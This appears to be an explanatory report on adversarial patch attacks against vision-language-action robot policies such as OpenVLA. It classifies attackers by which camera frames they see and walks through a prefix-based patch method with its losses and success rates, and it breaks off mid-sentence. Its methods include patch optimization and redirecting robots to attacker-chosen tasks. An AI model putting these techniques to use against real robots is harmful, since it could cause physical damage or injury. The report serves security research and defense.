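# Attacks on robots from a partial view: adversaries who see only the start of a run

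## Robots that act in a loop, and inputs made to mislead them

An adversarial attack on a robot is a change to what its sensors record, chosen to make its control program pick wrong actions. Research on such attacks grew out of work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can alter the label a neural network assigns to it. A robot arm may need several hundred actions to finish one job, and each action affects the next picture from its camera. An attacker must therefore decide how much of the job to watch before fixing the attack, a choice that doesn't arise with a single photograph. This report covers attackers who see only a short opening stretch and must then settle on one unchanging disturbance, usually a printed or digital patch, for the rest of the job.

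### The control loop

Take an arm with the instruction to put a black bowl on a plate. A camera takes a picture. The policy, which is the learned program that turns observations into actions, receives the picture and the instruction and outputs a small movement. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the bowl is on the plate or time runs out. Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the cycle as two equations:

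$$a_t = f(x_t, l)$$

$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $l$ is the instruction (the same at every step), $f$ is the policy and $a_t$ is the action. The state $s_t$ is the physical situation, meaning where the arm, the bowl and everything else are. The curly $\mathcal{T}$ is the real or simulated physics that turns a state and an action into the next state. The loop closes because the next image $x_{t+1}$ shows the new state $s_{t+1}$. An episode, or run, is one attempt at the job, from the first step to success or timeout. A trajectory is the run's whole sequence of images, states and actions, and the plain $T$ is its number of steps.

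An attacker who can tamper only with images changes $x_t$ directly. But if the altered image sends the gripper to the left of the bowl, the arm ends up in a state that the undisturbed run would never have reached, and the next image shows it there.

When a model mislabels a photograph, the error does not affect the next one. In a loop, one mistake can lead to others, but the policy can also correct it. Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, observed that errors in one dimension of movement tend to grow as a run goes on. However, the policy gets a new picture at each step, and if that picture shows the gripper to the left of the bowl, a decent policy steers right. Under one older attack, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues saw robots stray briefly and then, typically, recover. Fooling the policy once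 may therefore achieve nothing. The attacker has to keep fooling it, or fool it when the mistake is hard to undo, such as when the bowl is in mid-air.

How long an attack affects a robot also depends on what the policy remembers. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA, the model that most attack studies use, receives the instruction and the current image at each step, but no earlier images. Once a patch is gone, it affects OpenVLA only through where the bad actions left the arm and the bowl. Some later policies keep a history, so an attack on them could in principle also leave a trace inside the model.

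### What a vision-language-action model puts out

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large multimodal language model trained to generate robot actions directly. Developers usually build a VLA by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. *OpenVLA* (2024) did this with a seven-billion-parameter model and 970,000 recorded demonstrations, and its developers publicly released the weights and code.

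For a single arm, an action is normally seven numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, three give the change in its rotation, and the last opens or closes it. The first six describe small relative moves, such as "a little forward, a little down", rather than destinations. In the bowl task, the position numbers matter most until the gripper reaches the bowl, and then the seventh number becomes very important.

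OpenVLA produces these numbers the way a language model produces text. Its developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. The model predicts seven tokens to move the arm one step. Taowen Wang and colleagues point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack can make the model choose a wrong token while the arm moves almost exactly as it should have. An attack on a robot therefore has to push the token far from the correct one, whereas any wrong label counts as a success against a photo classifier.

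Some VLAs output continuous values instead of tokens. Physical Intelligence's π0 generates them with a separate component called an action expert (*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking*, 2026). OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained descendant of OpenVLA, also outputs continuous values. It takes in a second image from a wrist camera, plus readings of the arm's position (*Vision-Language-Action Models for Selective Robotic Disassembly*, 2025). A patch on the table may look quite different in the wrist camera's image, or be out of the frame.

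Many newer policies also predict an action chunk, a series of consecutive actions. The arm carries out some or all of them before the policy takes in another image. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the settings for the models attacked. OpenVLA predicts and executes one action at a time, OpenVLA-OFT predicts and executes eight, and SmolVLA predicts 50 but executes ten. Over 220 steps, OpenVLA processes up to 220 images and OpenVLA-OFT about 28. It isn't obvious which is easier to attack. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions based on one tampered image, which helps the attacker, but it also gives the attacker far fewer images to tamper with.

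### Perturbations, patches and gradients

The classic adversarial perturbation is a faint change spread over the whole image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, give the standard form:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ and keeps its size under a limit $\varepsilon$. Under the most common measure of size, no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so a person may not notice the difference. The attacker generally has to alter the image after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the policy.

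A patch covers only a small area of the image, but it need not be faint, and the attacker can change the pixels in that area as much as they like. Taowen Wang and colleagues tried patches covering 3 to 10 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image, and the larger ones caused more failures. Five percent is a square about 50 pixels on a side. An attacker can also print a patch and place it in the room, without access to the robot's electronics. The printed patch is a fixed perturbation, meaning that once chosen it stays the same for every frame, although its appearance in the image may shift a little with light and angle.

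Attackers usually compute the pixels with gradients. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error, and nudge all the weights accordingly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient. An attacker does the same calculation with the weights frozen and the patch's pixels as the thing to adjust. The procedure of Taowen Wang and colleagues goes like this:

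1. Fill the patch with random pixels and paste it into a recorded camera image.
2. Rotate and skew the result slightly at random, so that the patch does not depend on one exact viewing angle.
3. Run the policy and score its output against the attacker's objective.
4. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the patch, adjust the pixels, and repeat with new distortions and new images.

The objective in step 3 draws on knowledge of robots. One of the team's objectives finds, for each chosen action number, the end of its range farthest from the correct value, and pulls the output towards it. If the correct move is slightly left, the patch pushes for hard right. In simulation this drove OpenVLA's failure rate to 100 percent. On a physical arm, the attack's success rate over 100 trials was a little above 43 percent, which shows that results from digital patches don't fully carry over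 to printed ones.

Computing a gradient requires access to the inside of the model, and researchers classify attackers by how much of that access they have. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. "Gray-box" is used loosely for anything in between. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call their attacker gray-box because it cannot change the model's weights, command the arm or alter the controller. But it may use any internal information needed to compute the patch, including the model's attention maps (which record how strongly each word of the instruction is linked to each region of the image) and gradients traced back to the pixels. An attacker who can use both has nearly white-box access.

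An attacker without access to the target model can build the patch on a related model and hope that it transfers. Taowen Wang and colleagues computed patches on one version of OpenVLA that also caused runs of three other versions to fail, though transfer between versions that share a base model is about the easiest case. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) instead uses the earlier vision-language model from which a VLA was built.

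The access an attacker can realistically get depends on the robot. The weights of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are public, so a white-box attack on a warehouse that runs one of them is quite plausible. Physical Intelligence offers its latest models through a hosted service, where customers send in data and get actions back (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). To attack a hosted model, an attacker would need leaked weights or an attack built on another model that happened to transfer.

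### LIBERO and the attack success rate

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects. It has four commonly used suites of ten tasks each. The bowl task comes from the Spatial suite.

| Suite | What varies between tasks | Example | Step limit | OpenVLA failures, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where objects stand relative to each other | Put the bowl between plate and ramekin on the plate | 220 | 15.3% |
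| Object | Which object to handle | Put the alphabet soup in the basket | 280 | 11.6% |
| Goal | What to achieve | Open the cabinet's middle drawer | 300 | 20.8% |
| Long | Longer sequences, with varied objects and layouts | Put the book in the caddy's back compartment | 520 | 46.3% |

The step limits come from Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, and the failure rates from Taowen Wang and colleagues. Some papers call the Long suite LIBERO-10. *OpenVLA* reports about six actions per second on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a physical arm would take about 37 seconds for 220 steps and about 87 seconds for 520. A common protocol, which *NF-VLA* (2026) follows, runs each task 50 times from set starting positions, for 2,000 episodes in all.

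The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked episodes in which the robot fails its task. Running out of steps counts as failure, so a patch that only makes the arm waver can score as high as one that makes it smash the bowl. The ASR also includes failures that would have happened without an attack. OpenVLA fails 23.5 percent of its episodes without an attack, averaged over the suites. On Long it fails 46 percent, so an ASR of 46 percent there would mean that the attack had no effect. A patch of random noise raises the average failure rate to 28.3 percent, and the rate on Spatial from 15.3 to 28.8 percent. Results for a carefully computed patch should therefore be compared with the failure rates under random noise as well as those without an attack.

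### The models in use and the models under attack

OpenVLA fails often because it is an older model. In November, *Beyond Which* (2026) reported average success rates on LIBERO of 76.5 percent for OpenVLA, 97.1 for OpenVLA-OFT, 96.9 for π0.5 and 98.9 for the paper's own model. *VLA-Δ* (2026) reports 97.0 percent for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. One percentage point is 20 episodes in 2,000, so the order of the leading models means little.

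The strongest commercial systems are harder to rank because their makers test them on their own tasks. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable VLA. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported that it sorted car parts with 96 percent success in a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, though Google did not disclose the number of trials. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in November 2026 as its general-purpose models also began to run robots, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*.

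Research on attacks lags well behind all this. When Li and colleagues surveyed the existing methods in 2025, they found that most had been tested only on OpenVLA, and only in simulation. They then tested the methods on two more models, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a variant of π0 that uses tokens. A patch attack that made OpenVLA fail every time had an average attack success rate of 54.7 percent on SpatialVLA and 24.8 percent on π0-fast. Some of the SpatialVLA failures must be ordinary ones, since that model's usual success rate on LIBERO is only about 78 percent. OpenVLA seems unusually easy to attack, so results from it alone probably overstate how fragile VLAs are in general.

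Some 2026 studies have moved on to stronger models. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, tested gradient attacks on OpenVLA-OFT. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, who introduced the attack computed from the opening frames of a run, tested it on four versions of OpenVLA and a newer model called Hume, but not on π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT or GR00T.

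## What the attacker sees, and when

Papers on robot attacks usually state how much the attacker knows about the model, but they are vaguer about which camera frames the attacker has when choosing the perturbation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of attack in a table. The table has columns for gradients, queries, recorded demonstrations and so on, but none for which moments of the attacked run the attacker sees.

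What the attacker sees, and when, can mostly be described by which frames the perturbation at step $t$ may depend on. There are five cases. In what follows, $\delta_t$ is that perturbation, $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the frames of the attacked episode, $D$ is a set of frames from other episodes, and $g$ is the procedure that turns frames into a perturbation.

| Attacker | Frames the attacker can use | Perturbation at step $t$ |
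|---|---|---|
| Full-trajectory | All frames of the episode | $\delta_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_T)$ |
| Prefix | The first $K$ frames, with one choice kept for every later step | $\delta_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_K)$ for $t > K$ |
| Dataset | Frames from other episodes only | $\delta_t = g(D)$ |
| Streaming | Past frames, with continual updating | $\delta_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ |
| Current-frame | Past frames and the current one, with a new perturbation each step | $\delta_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ |

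For the full-trajectory, prefix and dataset attackers, the right-hand side contains no $t$, so the perturbation is the same at every step where it applies. A full-trajectory attacker could prepare a separate perturbation for each step, but the definition by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues allows only one patch.

### Attacks that fit each answer

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to full-trajectory access. The attack recolours the surface of the object the robot has to handle. It computes the colours over all the steps of simulated runs, giving more weight to frames where the picture changes quickly. In one sample run, the weight is 0.20 at step 10 and 0.90 at step 100, when the gripper grasps the object.

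OpenVLA fails 24.1 percent of its episodes with the ordinary objects and 31.1 percent with random noise on their surfaces. Colours computed from a single frame raise the failure rate to 69.0 percent, and computing them over the whole run raises it to 82.9 percent. The complete method, which also makes the colours vary smoothly across the object, reaches 88.1 percent. A single frame is therefore enough to produce most of the increase, which helps an attacker who sees only a few frames.

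The prefix attacker comes from Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, who assume $K$ is much smaller than $T$ and apply the patch from step $K+1$ onward.

Dataset attackers do all their computing before the run. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes an early example from 2020, CopyCAT. For each action the attacker might want, CopyCAT computes one mask that makes the policy favour that action on average over a set of recorded observations. During the run, the attacker only has to add the mask to the image. According to the survey, such universal perturbations work less well than ones made for each observation, but they take very little computation to apply.

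Sometimes an attack is possible only because it takes so little time to apply. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, 2021) attacks programs that play Atari games, where a new image arrives about every 17 milliseconds. Many earlier attacks were too slow for that, but adding a precomputed perturbation took about 0.027 milliseconds. At its strongest, it eliminated the programs' performance entirely. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly attacks VLAs with a single patch that works across models, tasks and camera viewpoints.

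*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) reports mixed results against diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into an action. It includes both a fresh perturbation for every inference and a fixed one trained on the policy's own dataset. In one set-up, the robot succeeded at moving a can 16 percent of the time with a fixed patch, compared with 90 percent with a patch of random noise. In one set-up of a lifting task, it succeeded every time with either patch.

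Current-frame attackers can respond to whatever the robot is doing. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks world-action models, which are policies that learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. Each time the policy is about to plan its next actions, the attacker intercepts the camera image, tries faint random changes to it, and measures how far each one moves the policy's output. The attacker then adjusts the image in the direction that moves the output most. This takes 17 queries by default and requires no access to the weights.

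One model's success rate on LIBERO fell from 96.5 to 43.1 percent. Two others' rates fell from 98.1 to 61.5 percent and from 98.4 to 66.1 percent. But random noise of the same strength lowered those two rates to 71.0 and 75.2 percent, so the search itself accounts for only about nine points of each drop.

An attacker who knows the victim only from old recordings can still be a current-frame attacker. Fan and colleagues start with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. They use these, plus practice in a matching environment, to train a stand-in policy, a model of how sensor readings respond to actions, and a score for how far a state departs from the recorded behaviour. At each step $t$ of the attacked run, the attacker reads the current sensor values and searches for a small change to them, $\delta_t$, that would lead the stand-in policy into a high-scoring state. The real controller then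 receives the altered readings. The attack never queries that controller during the search, and it beat every other attack with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions.

Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, mix old and new frames in another way. They use a diffusion policy's training episodes to compute four patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. During the current episode, a human operator watches the robot and presses keys to insert one of the patches, or none, into the video stream.

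With that small choice, operators steered the robot to a target of their own in all 40 trials on each of four tasks, one of which used a physical wheeled robot. On the simulated indoor navigation task, the patches shifted the robot's actions in the intended direction only about 66 to 70 percent of the time. The operators still succeeded every time because they could see each error and correct it.

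Clean examples of the streaming attacker are hard to find. Xiao, Peng and Sun (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced "online sequential attacks", which exploit the similarity between successive frames. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) gives an explicit update rule for agents that share processed sensor data. With the arguments of the loss left out, it reads:

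$$\delta^{(t+1)} \leftarrow H_{t \to t+1}(\delta^{(t)}) - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

$H$ shifts the old perturbation to account for the attacker's own movement, and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is a current-frame attack because the gradient comes from the new frame's data. Without the gradient term, it would be a pure streaming attack.

Slow computation can also turn a current-frame attacker into a streaming one. On one model, the BadWAM search took about 2.6 seconds per planning step with one query and almost 29 seconds with 32, though the prototype also spent time collecting statistics. A simulator can be paused during the search, but if a physical robot kept moving, the intercepted image would be well out of date by the time the perturbation was ready.

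### Access, means and goals

Which frames an attacker sees is separate from how much access the attacker has to the model. Qi Li and colleagues used every current frame with only black-box access, and made one model fail in about 57 percent of its runs. Taowen Wang and colleagues used frames from other episodes with white-box access, and made OpenVLA fail in all of its runs. This comparison is not evidence that current frames are of little use, because the attacks also differ in the target model, the access to it and the kind of perturbation.

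The attacker's timing also depends on what they can change. Someone who tampers with the scene, using a printed patch or a painted object, normally gets one perturbation per run, while someone who can alter the video stream can replace the perturbation at every frame.

Third, the attacker can change the instruction. In *SABER* (2026), an attacking program edits the wording without access to the VLA's internals, and it learns how well an edit worked only from a complete run. One of its goals is to make the robot take many more steps than the task needs. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* also targets the wording, and its search tests each candidate wording on the states that wording leads to.

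An attacker may want to cause any failure at all or one particular behaviour, and causing a particular behaviour seems to require current frames. When Yin and colleagues held one directional patch in place for 150 steps, the robot drifted steadily off its line, but the drift stayed small when an operator could switch patches.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, used a fixed perturbation to make a robot do a task the attacker chose instead of the one the user requested. For example, the user asks the robot to place an object, and it turns on a stove. Averaged over five models, a faint change to the whole image achieved this in 75.9 percent of runs on layouts that were not used to compute the change.

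The policies' existing skills probably explain the difference. The models Ye and colleagues attacked had the skills for the substitute task, so once redirected they could use each new image to stay on course. Yin and colleagues found that one of their policies had learned a single goal and failed all 40 trials when they moved that goal. In their study, the operator had to supply the corrections.

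| Attack | Frames behind the perturbation | Access to the model | What changes | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All steps of simulated runs | White-box | Object surface | Any failure, or chosen movements |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | First $K$ frames | Gray-box, close to white-box | Patch in the scene | Any failure |
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | Other episodes | White-box | Patch in the image or scene | Any failure, or chosen action values |
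| Qi Li and colleagues | Current frame | Black-box queries | Video stream | Any failure |
| Fan and colleagues | Current sensor readings | None | Sensor readings | Unsafe behaviour |
| Yin and colleagues | Current frame, to choose a ready-made patch | White-box | Video stream | Chosen destination |

### Three objectives for one patch

Taowen Wang and colleagues presented their patch attack at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025. The attack has three versions, which use the same optimization procedure but minimize different scores.

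The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) is the version described earlier, which pulls each chosen action number towards the far end of its range, $y_{adv}$. OpenVLA gives a probability to each of the 256 bins for an action number. The attack multiplies each bin's value $y_b$ by its probability $F(x+\delta)_b$ and adds up the results:

$$y_{soft} = \sum_b F(x+\delta)_b \, y_b, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{UADA} = \mathbb{E} \sum_i \left(y^i_{soft} - y^i_{adv}\right)^2$$

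Here $i$ runs over the chosen action numbers. The average $y_{soft}$ is useful because it shifts a little with every small change to the patch. The single most probable bin gives the optimizer no useful gradient, because it stays the same for a while and then jumps.

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) works on the three position numbers together. With $y$ for the correct movement and $\hat{y}$ for the movement under the patch, the score is:

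$$\mathcal{L}_{UPA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \cos(\hat{y}, y) + \beta \frac{1}{\|\hat{y} - y\|_2}\right]$$

The cosine is lowest when the arm moves in the direction opposite to the correct one, and the fraction shrinks as the two movements get further apart. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and $\beta$ to 0.2, so direction counts for more.

In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker picks a value in advance and trains the patch to make the model output the matching token, using standard cross-entropy loss. In the main experiments the value is zero, which for a position number means no movement along that axis. The attacker chooses the robot's behaviour only in a narrow sense, by fixing an action without giving the robot another task to complete. The main measure of the attack's success was how often the robot failed.

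In simulation, the failure rate without an attack was 23.5 percent. UADA on the position numbers raised the average to 100 percent, and UPA raised it to 89.7 percent. TMA also reached 100 percent when it froze all three position numbers, but only 67.6 percent when it froze rotation about the x axis. A gripper can pick up a bowl without that rotation, so freezing it often does no harm.

The special objectives look less important next to the team's baseline, which caused at least 99.5 percent failure in the same tests. The baseline only pushes the output away from the correct token, as an attack on a photo classifier would. The robot-specific objective made a visible difference when the patches came from real-world recordings. With those patches, the baseline reached 78.8 percent on the position numbers, while UADA reached 100 percent.

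Ordinary failures should add little to the result of about 43 percent on a physical arm, because the team used only tasks that the policy could do without the patch, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

This is a dataset attack, although Xiaofei Wang and colleagues describe it as one with access to the entire rollout. The published algorithm takes a dataset of frames and draws six at a time. The researchers made the main simulated patches with the Long suite and a version of OpenVLA trained on it. UADA on the position numbers then made every run fail on Spatial, Object and Goal, though the patch used no frames from those suites. They made other patches from real-world recordings in BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 trajectories, and UADA still made every run fail in the simulator. They chose where to paste the patch in each suite so that it would not cover objects or the robot, but they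 did not use the runs under attack to compute its pixels.

An attacker with a dataset of complete recordings sees grasps and placements that a prefix attacker may never see, but a prefix attacker sees the current run's table, lighting and camera angle, which the dataset may lack. Neither set of frames contains the other, so it makes little sense to rank one attacker above the other in general.

The team's patches had a limited effect when transferred to LLaRA, a different VLA in a different simulator. The failure rate on the easiest tasks rose from 10.0 percent to at most 16.3 percent.

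### Cases at the edges

When $K = 0$, the prefix attacker sees nothing of the run. Without any other data, it can do little better than a patch of random noise, which causes a 28.3 percent failure rate. With a good dataset $D$, the same attacker can mount the attack of Taowen Wang and colleagues, which reaches 100 percent. Readers can therefore learn very little about how dangerous an attacker is from a threat model that gives $K$ but leaves out $D$.

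A larger $K$ gives a prefix attacker more information but less time to use it. At $K = T$, the attacker has seen the whole episode but has nothing left to attack, because the patch goes in at step $K+1$. The full-trajectory attacker also sees all $T$ frames, but has the patch in place from step 1. This is possible only if someone can watch the run and then replay it from the start, as in a simulator.

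An attacker who filmed all of yesterday's run of the same task is strictly a dataset attacker, since the film shows another episode. But if a factory resets every part to the same spot, and the policy responds to the same image in the same way, the film shows nearly what today's run would look like without the attack. The attacker then has almost everything that full-trajectory access would provide. The film is less useful if someone rearranges the table overnight.

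Ye and colleagues provide some evidence of how much attacks weaken on new layouts. They count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, and they test each perturbation both on the layouts used to compute it and on new ones. With a faint change to the whole image, their own method's success rate fell from 85.2 percent on the old layouts to 75.9 percent on the new ones, while that of an older attack with fixed targets fell only from 46.9 to 43.2 percent. The success rate of TRAP, a patch attack that also targets the model's written reasoning, fell from 64.0 to 44.0 percent in another simulator. Success rates thus fell by about 4 to 20 percentage points, but all three attacks still worked on new layouts.

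### The clean run and the attacked run

Full-trajectory access is also a problem because the frames show the clean run, and the attack will produce a different one.

Write $o(s)$ for the image that the camera takes in state $s$. In the clean run, $x_t = o(s_t)$. With a patch $p$ in view, the robot reaches other states $\hat{s}_t$, and the policy receives $o(\hat{s}_t) \oplus p$, where $\oplus$ means pasting the patch onto the image. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues define the full-trajectory setting like this:

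$$\hat{a}_t = f(x_t \oplus p, l), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

Taken literally, this means the policy receives frames from the clean run with a patch added, wherever the arm is in the attacked run. These frames are correct at the first step, when the two runs share a state. After the first wrong movement, $x_t$ shows a state that the attacked run will not reach.

So an attacker who has seen all 220 frames of a clean run can be sure of only the first frame of the attacked one. The prefix attacker has fewer frames, but they are more reliable because all $K$ come from the real episode. The last shows where the robot is just before the patch goes in. Streaming and current-frame attackers don't have this problem, since their frames already show the effects of their attack.

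Ye and colleagues measured how much relying on recorded runs weakens an attack. Their method runs the robot in a simulator with the current perturbation and records the states it reaches. At selected states, it gives the same model the unmodified image and the attacker's instruction, and records the model's action. It then adjusts the perturbation so that the model takes that action under the user's instruction, and repeats the process with a new run. The comparison method keeps its original frames and target actions throughout.

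For a faint change to the whole image on one model, refreshing the targets raised success from 43.6 to 58.4 percent on the old layouts and from 35.2 to 54.8 percent on the new ones. Concentrating on the point where the robot stopped making progress, while preserving the behaviour that had got it there, then raised success to 89.2 and 79.6 percent.

The team also tried drawing on states from all earlier rounds as well as the latest one, with the same number of samples per update. Success on the old layouts fell to 36.4 percent, from 58.4 percent with the latest round alone. The current version of the perturbation may never produce some of the states that earlier versions did. In a single-scene example, three perturbations computed from recordings matched the target actions on those recordings better than the team's own perturbation did, but all three failed when the robot ran.

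The advantage is smaller for patches. Averaged over five models, the full method raised success on new layouts from the older attack's 46.2 percent to 50.6 percent, but it did worse than the older attack on two models, by 5.2 points on one and 0.4 on the other. With printed patches and a physical arm, it succeeded in 8 of 15 trials against 4 of 15 for the older attack, but these are too few trials to be sure of the size of the gain.

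All of these figures are for attacks that make the robot complete a particular task, which requires the perturbation to produce suitable actions at every stage. Causing a failure is much easier. Taowen Wang and colleagues computed their patches only from recorded frames, which showed none of the states the patches would lead to, and OpenVLA still failed every time.

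## A patch computed from the first frames of a run

In the attack that Xiaofei Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, the robot first works undisturbed for $K$ steps. The attacker then computes one patch from those steps and leaves it in view until the run ends. The experiments set $K$ to 10, 20, 30 and 40, so at OpenVLA's speed the attacker watches for about two to seven seconds.

### What the attacker has, and which steps count

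For each of the $K$ steps, the attacker has the camera image $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state $s_t$. One part of the attack requires the gripper's position in space, which the state includes. Someone filming the robot from across the room would have to estimate that position from the video.

The paper defines the best patch as the one that does most damage over the observed steps:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{L}_{adv}\left(\{s_t\}_{t=1}^{K}, \{\hat{s}_t\}_{t=1}^{K}\right)$$

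$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of patches that respect the limits on size and pixel values, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ measures how far the attacked states $\hat{s}_t$ are from the clean states $s_t$. The patch goes in at step $K+1$, when the robot is still exactly where the clean run left it. Only the damage from then on counts towards the attack's effect:

$$\mathcal{E}_{suffix}(p^*) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}\left(\{s_t\}_{t=K+1}^{T}, \{\hat{s}_t\}_{t=K+1}^{T}\right)$$

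The actual method differs slightly from the formula. By the time the attacker computes the patch, the first $K$ steps are over, so nobody can observe the states the patch would have caused. The attacker instead pastes the patch onto the $K$ recorded images, runs the model on each, and measures how its attention and proposed movement change. The robot doesn't move during this calculation. The experiments also use a simpler measure than the one in the formula, recording only whether the robot failed its task.

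### Choosing the spot

The attack picks the patch's position before its pixels. OpenVLA divides the image into a grid of squares. The attacker takes the model's attention map for frame $K$, the last one seen, and does the following:

1. Give each square the highest attention value that any piece of the instruction assigns to it.
2. Slide a window of three by three squares over the grid, adding up the nine values at each position.
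3. Put the patch where the total is highest.

In symbols, with $z$ running over the pieces of the instruction and $A^{(K)}$ for the attention values at frame $K$, the value of the square in row $i$ and column $j$ is:

$$S[i,j] = \max_{z} A^{(K)}_{z}[i,j]$$

The window is 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image. That is smaller than the 5 percent patches in most other studies.

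Using the attention from only the last frame worked slightly better than averaging it over all observed frames. At $K = 30$ the ASR was 81.0 percent with the last frame and 77.7 percent with the average. At $K = 10$ the two were almost equal, at 58.7 and 58.0 percent.

This procedure can place the patch over objects in the task. If the instruction mentions a black bowl, the squares with the most attention may well show the bowl, and the patch will then cover it. Taowen Wang and colleagues avoided such positions, and this difference makes the results below harder to interpret.

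### Moving attention off the named objects

The attacker now adjusts the pixels to minimize the sum of two losses. One of them, the semantic loss, concerns the nouns in the instruction, such as "bowl" and "plate". For each noun $n$ and each observed frame $t$, the attacker adds up the attention of the tokens that make up the noun and finds the average position of that attention on the grid, weighted by its strength. This gives a point $c_{n,t}$ without the patch and a point $\hat{c}_{n,t}$ with it. The loss is minus the squared distance between them, summed over nouns and frames:

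$$\mathcal{L}_{sem} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \sum_{n} \left\| \hat{c}_{n,t} - c_{n,t} \right\|^2$$

If the patch shifts the point for "bowl" six squares to the right, the squared distance is 36. A six-square shift in any other direction would score the same, since the loss rewards only distance. If the model links "bowl" to an empty part of the table, the arm may reach for the wrong place.

The team calls the shift a proxy and doesn't claim that attention explains the model's decisions. Its pictures of four tasks show the attention peaks for nouns such as "bowl" and "book" moving to the background or to areas next to the patch. The loss trains for this shift, so the pictures confirm that the optimization worked, but they are weaker evidence that the shift makes the robot fail. A patch that covers the bowl would also move attention off it, whatever its pattern.

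### Pulling the arm towards a sharp turn

The trajectory loss uses the gripper's recorded positions $P_1, \dots, P_K$. Robot arms usually move along smooth paths, so the team looks for a direction that would make the path as jagged as possible. It draws 100 random directions in space and scales each one to the length of a typical step. For each direction $d_u$, it extends the recorded path in a straight line, through $P_K + d_u$, $P_K + 2d_u$ and so on. It then fits a smooth curve $\mathbf{r}(t)$ through all the points (a cubic spline) and computes the curvature:

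$$\kappa(t) = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}'(t) \times \mathbf{r}''(t)\|}{\|\mathbf{r}'(t)\|^3}$$

A path's curvature at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the path there, so a tighter bend has higher curvature. The attacker picks the direction $d_{u^*}$ that raises the path's maximum curvature the most above that of the recorded part. Because the recorded part is the same for every candidate, this is the direction whose extended path has the sharpest bend.

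Suppose the gripper has been moving right in a straight line, one centimetre per step, and there are only three candidates. For a long straight path, the spline bends most sharply at $P_K$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the old direction and the new one, the curvature there is $2\sqrt{3}\,\sin(\theta/2)/\cos^2(\theta/2)$ per centimetre.

| Candidate | Angle $\theta$ | Maximum curvature, per cm |
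|---|---|---|
| Onward | 0° | 0 |
| Sideways | 90° | 4.9 |
| Almost straight back | 170° | about 454 |

Turning almost straight back gives more than 90 times the curvature, because the spline has to slow nearly to a stop to turn round and the curvature formula divides by the cube of the speed. (At exactly 180 degrees the path retraces itself and the formula gives zero over zero, but a random direction will almost never hit that angle.) With 100 random directions, the best one is typically within about 10 degrees of straight back. An attacker could therefore get nearly the same target by reversing the gripper's last movement, at least when the gripper has been moving in a fairly straight line.

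The search can also fail if the recorded path already contains a sharper bend than any candidate would add, because the maximum curvature then stays about the same whichever candidate the attacker picks. That may be why the extended path was more curved than the recorded one in only about 71 percent of cases at $K = 10$, compared with 91 percent at $K = 20$ and 82 percent at $K = 30$.

The loss then rewards the patch for turning the model's proposed movement towards the chosen direction:

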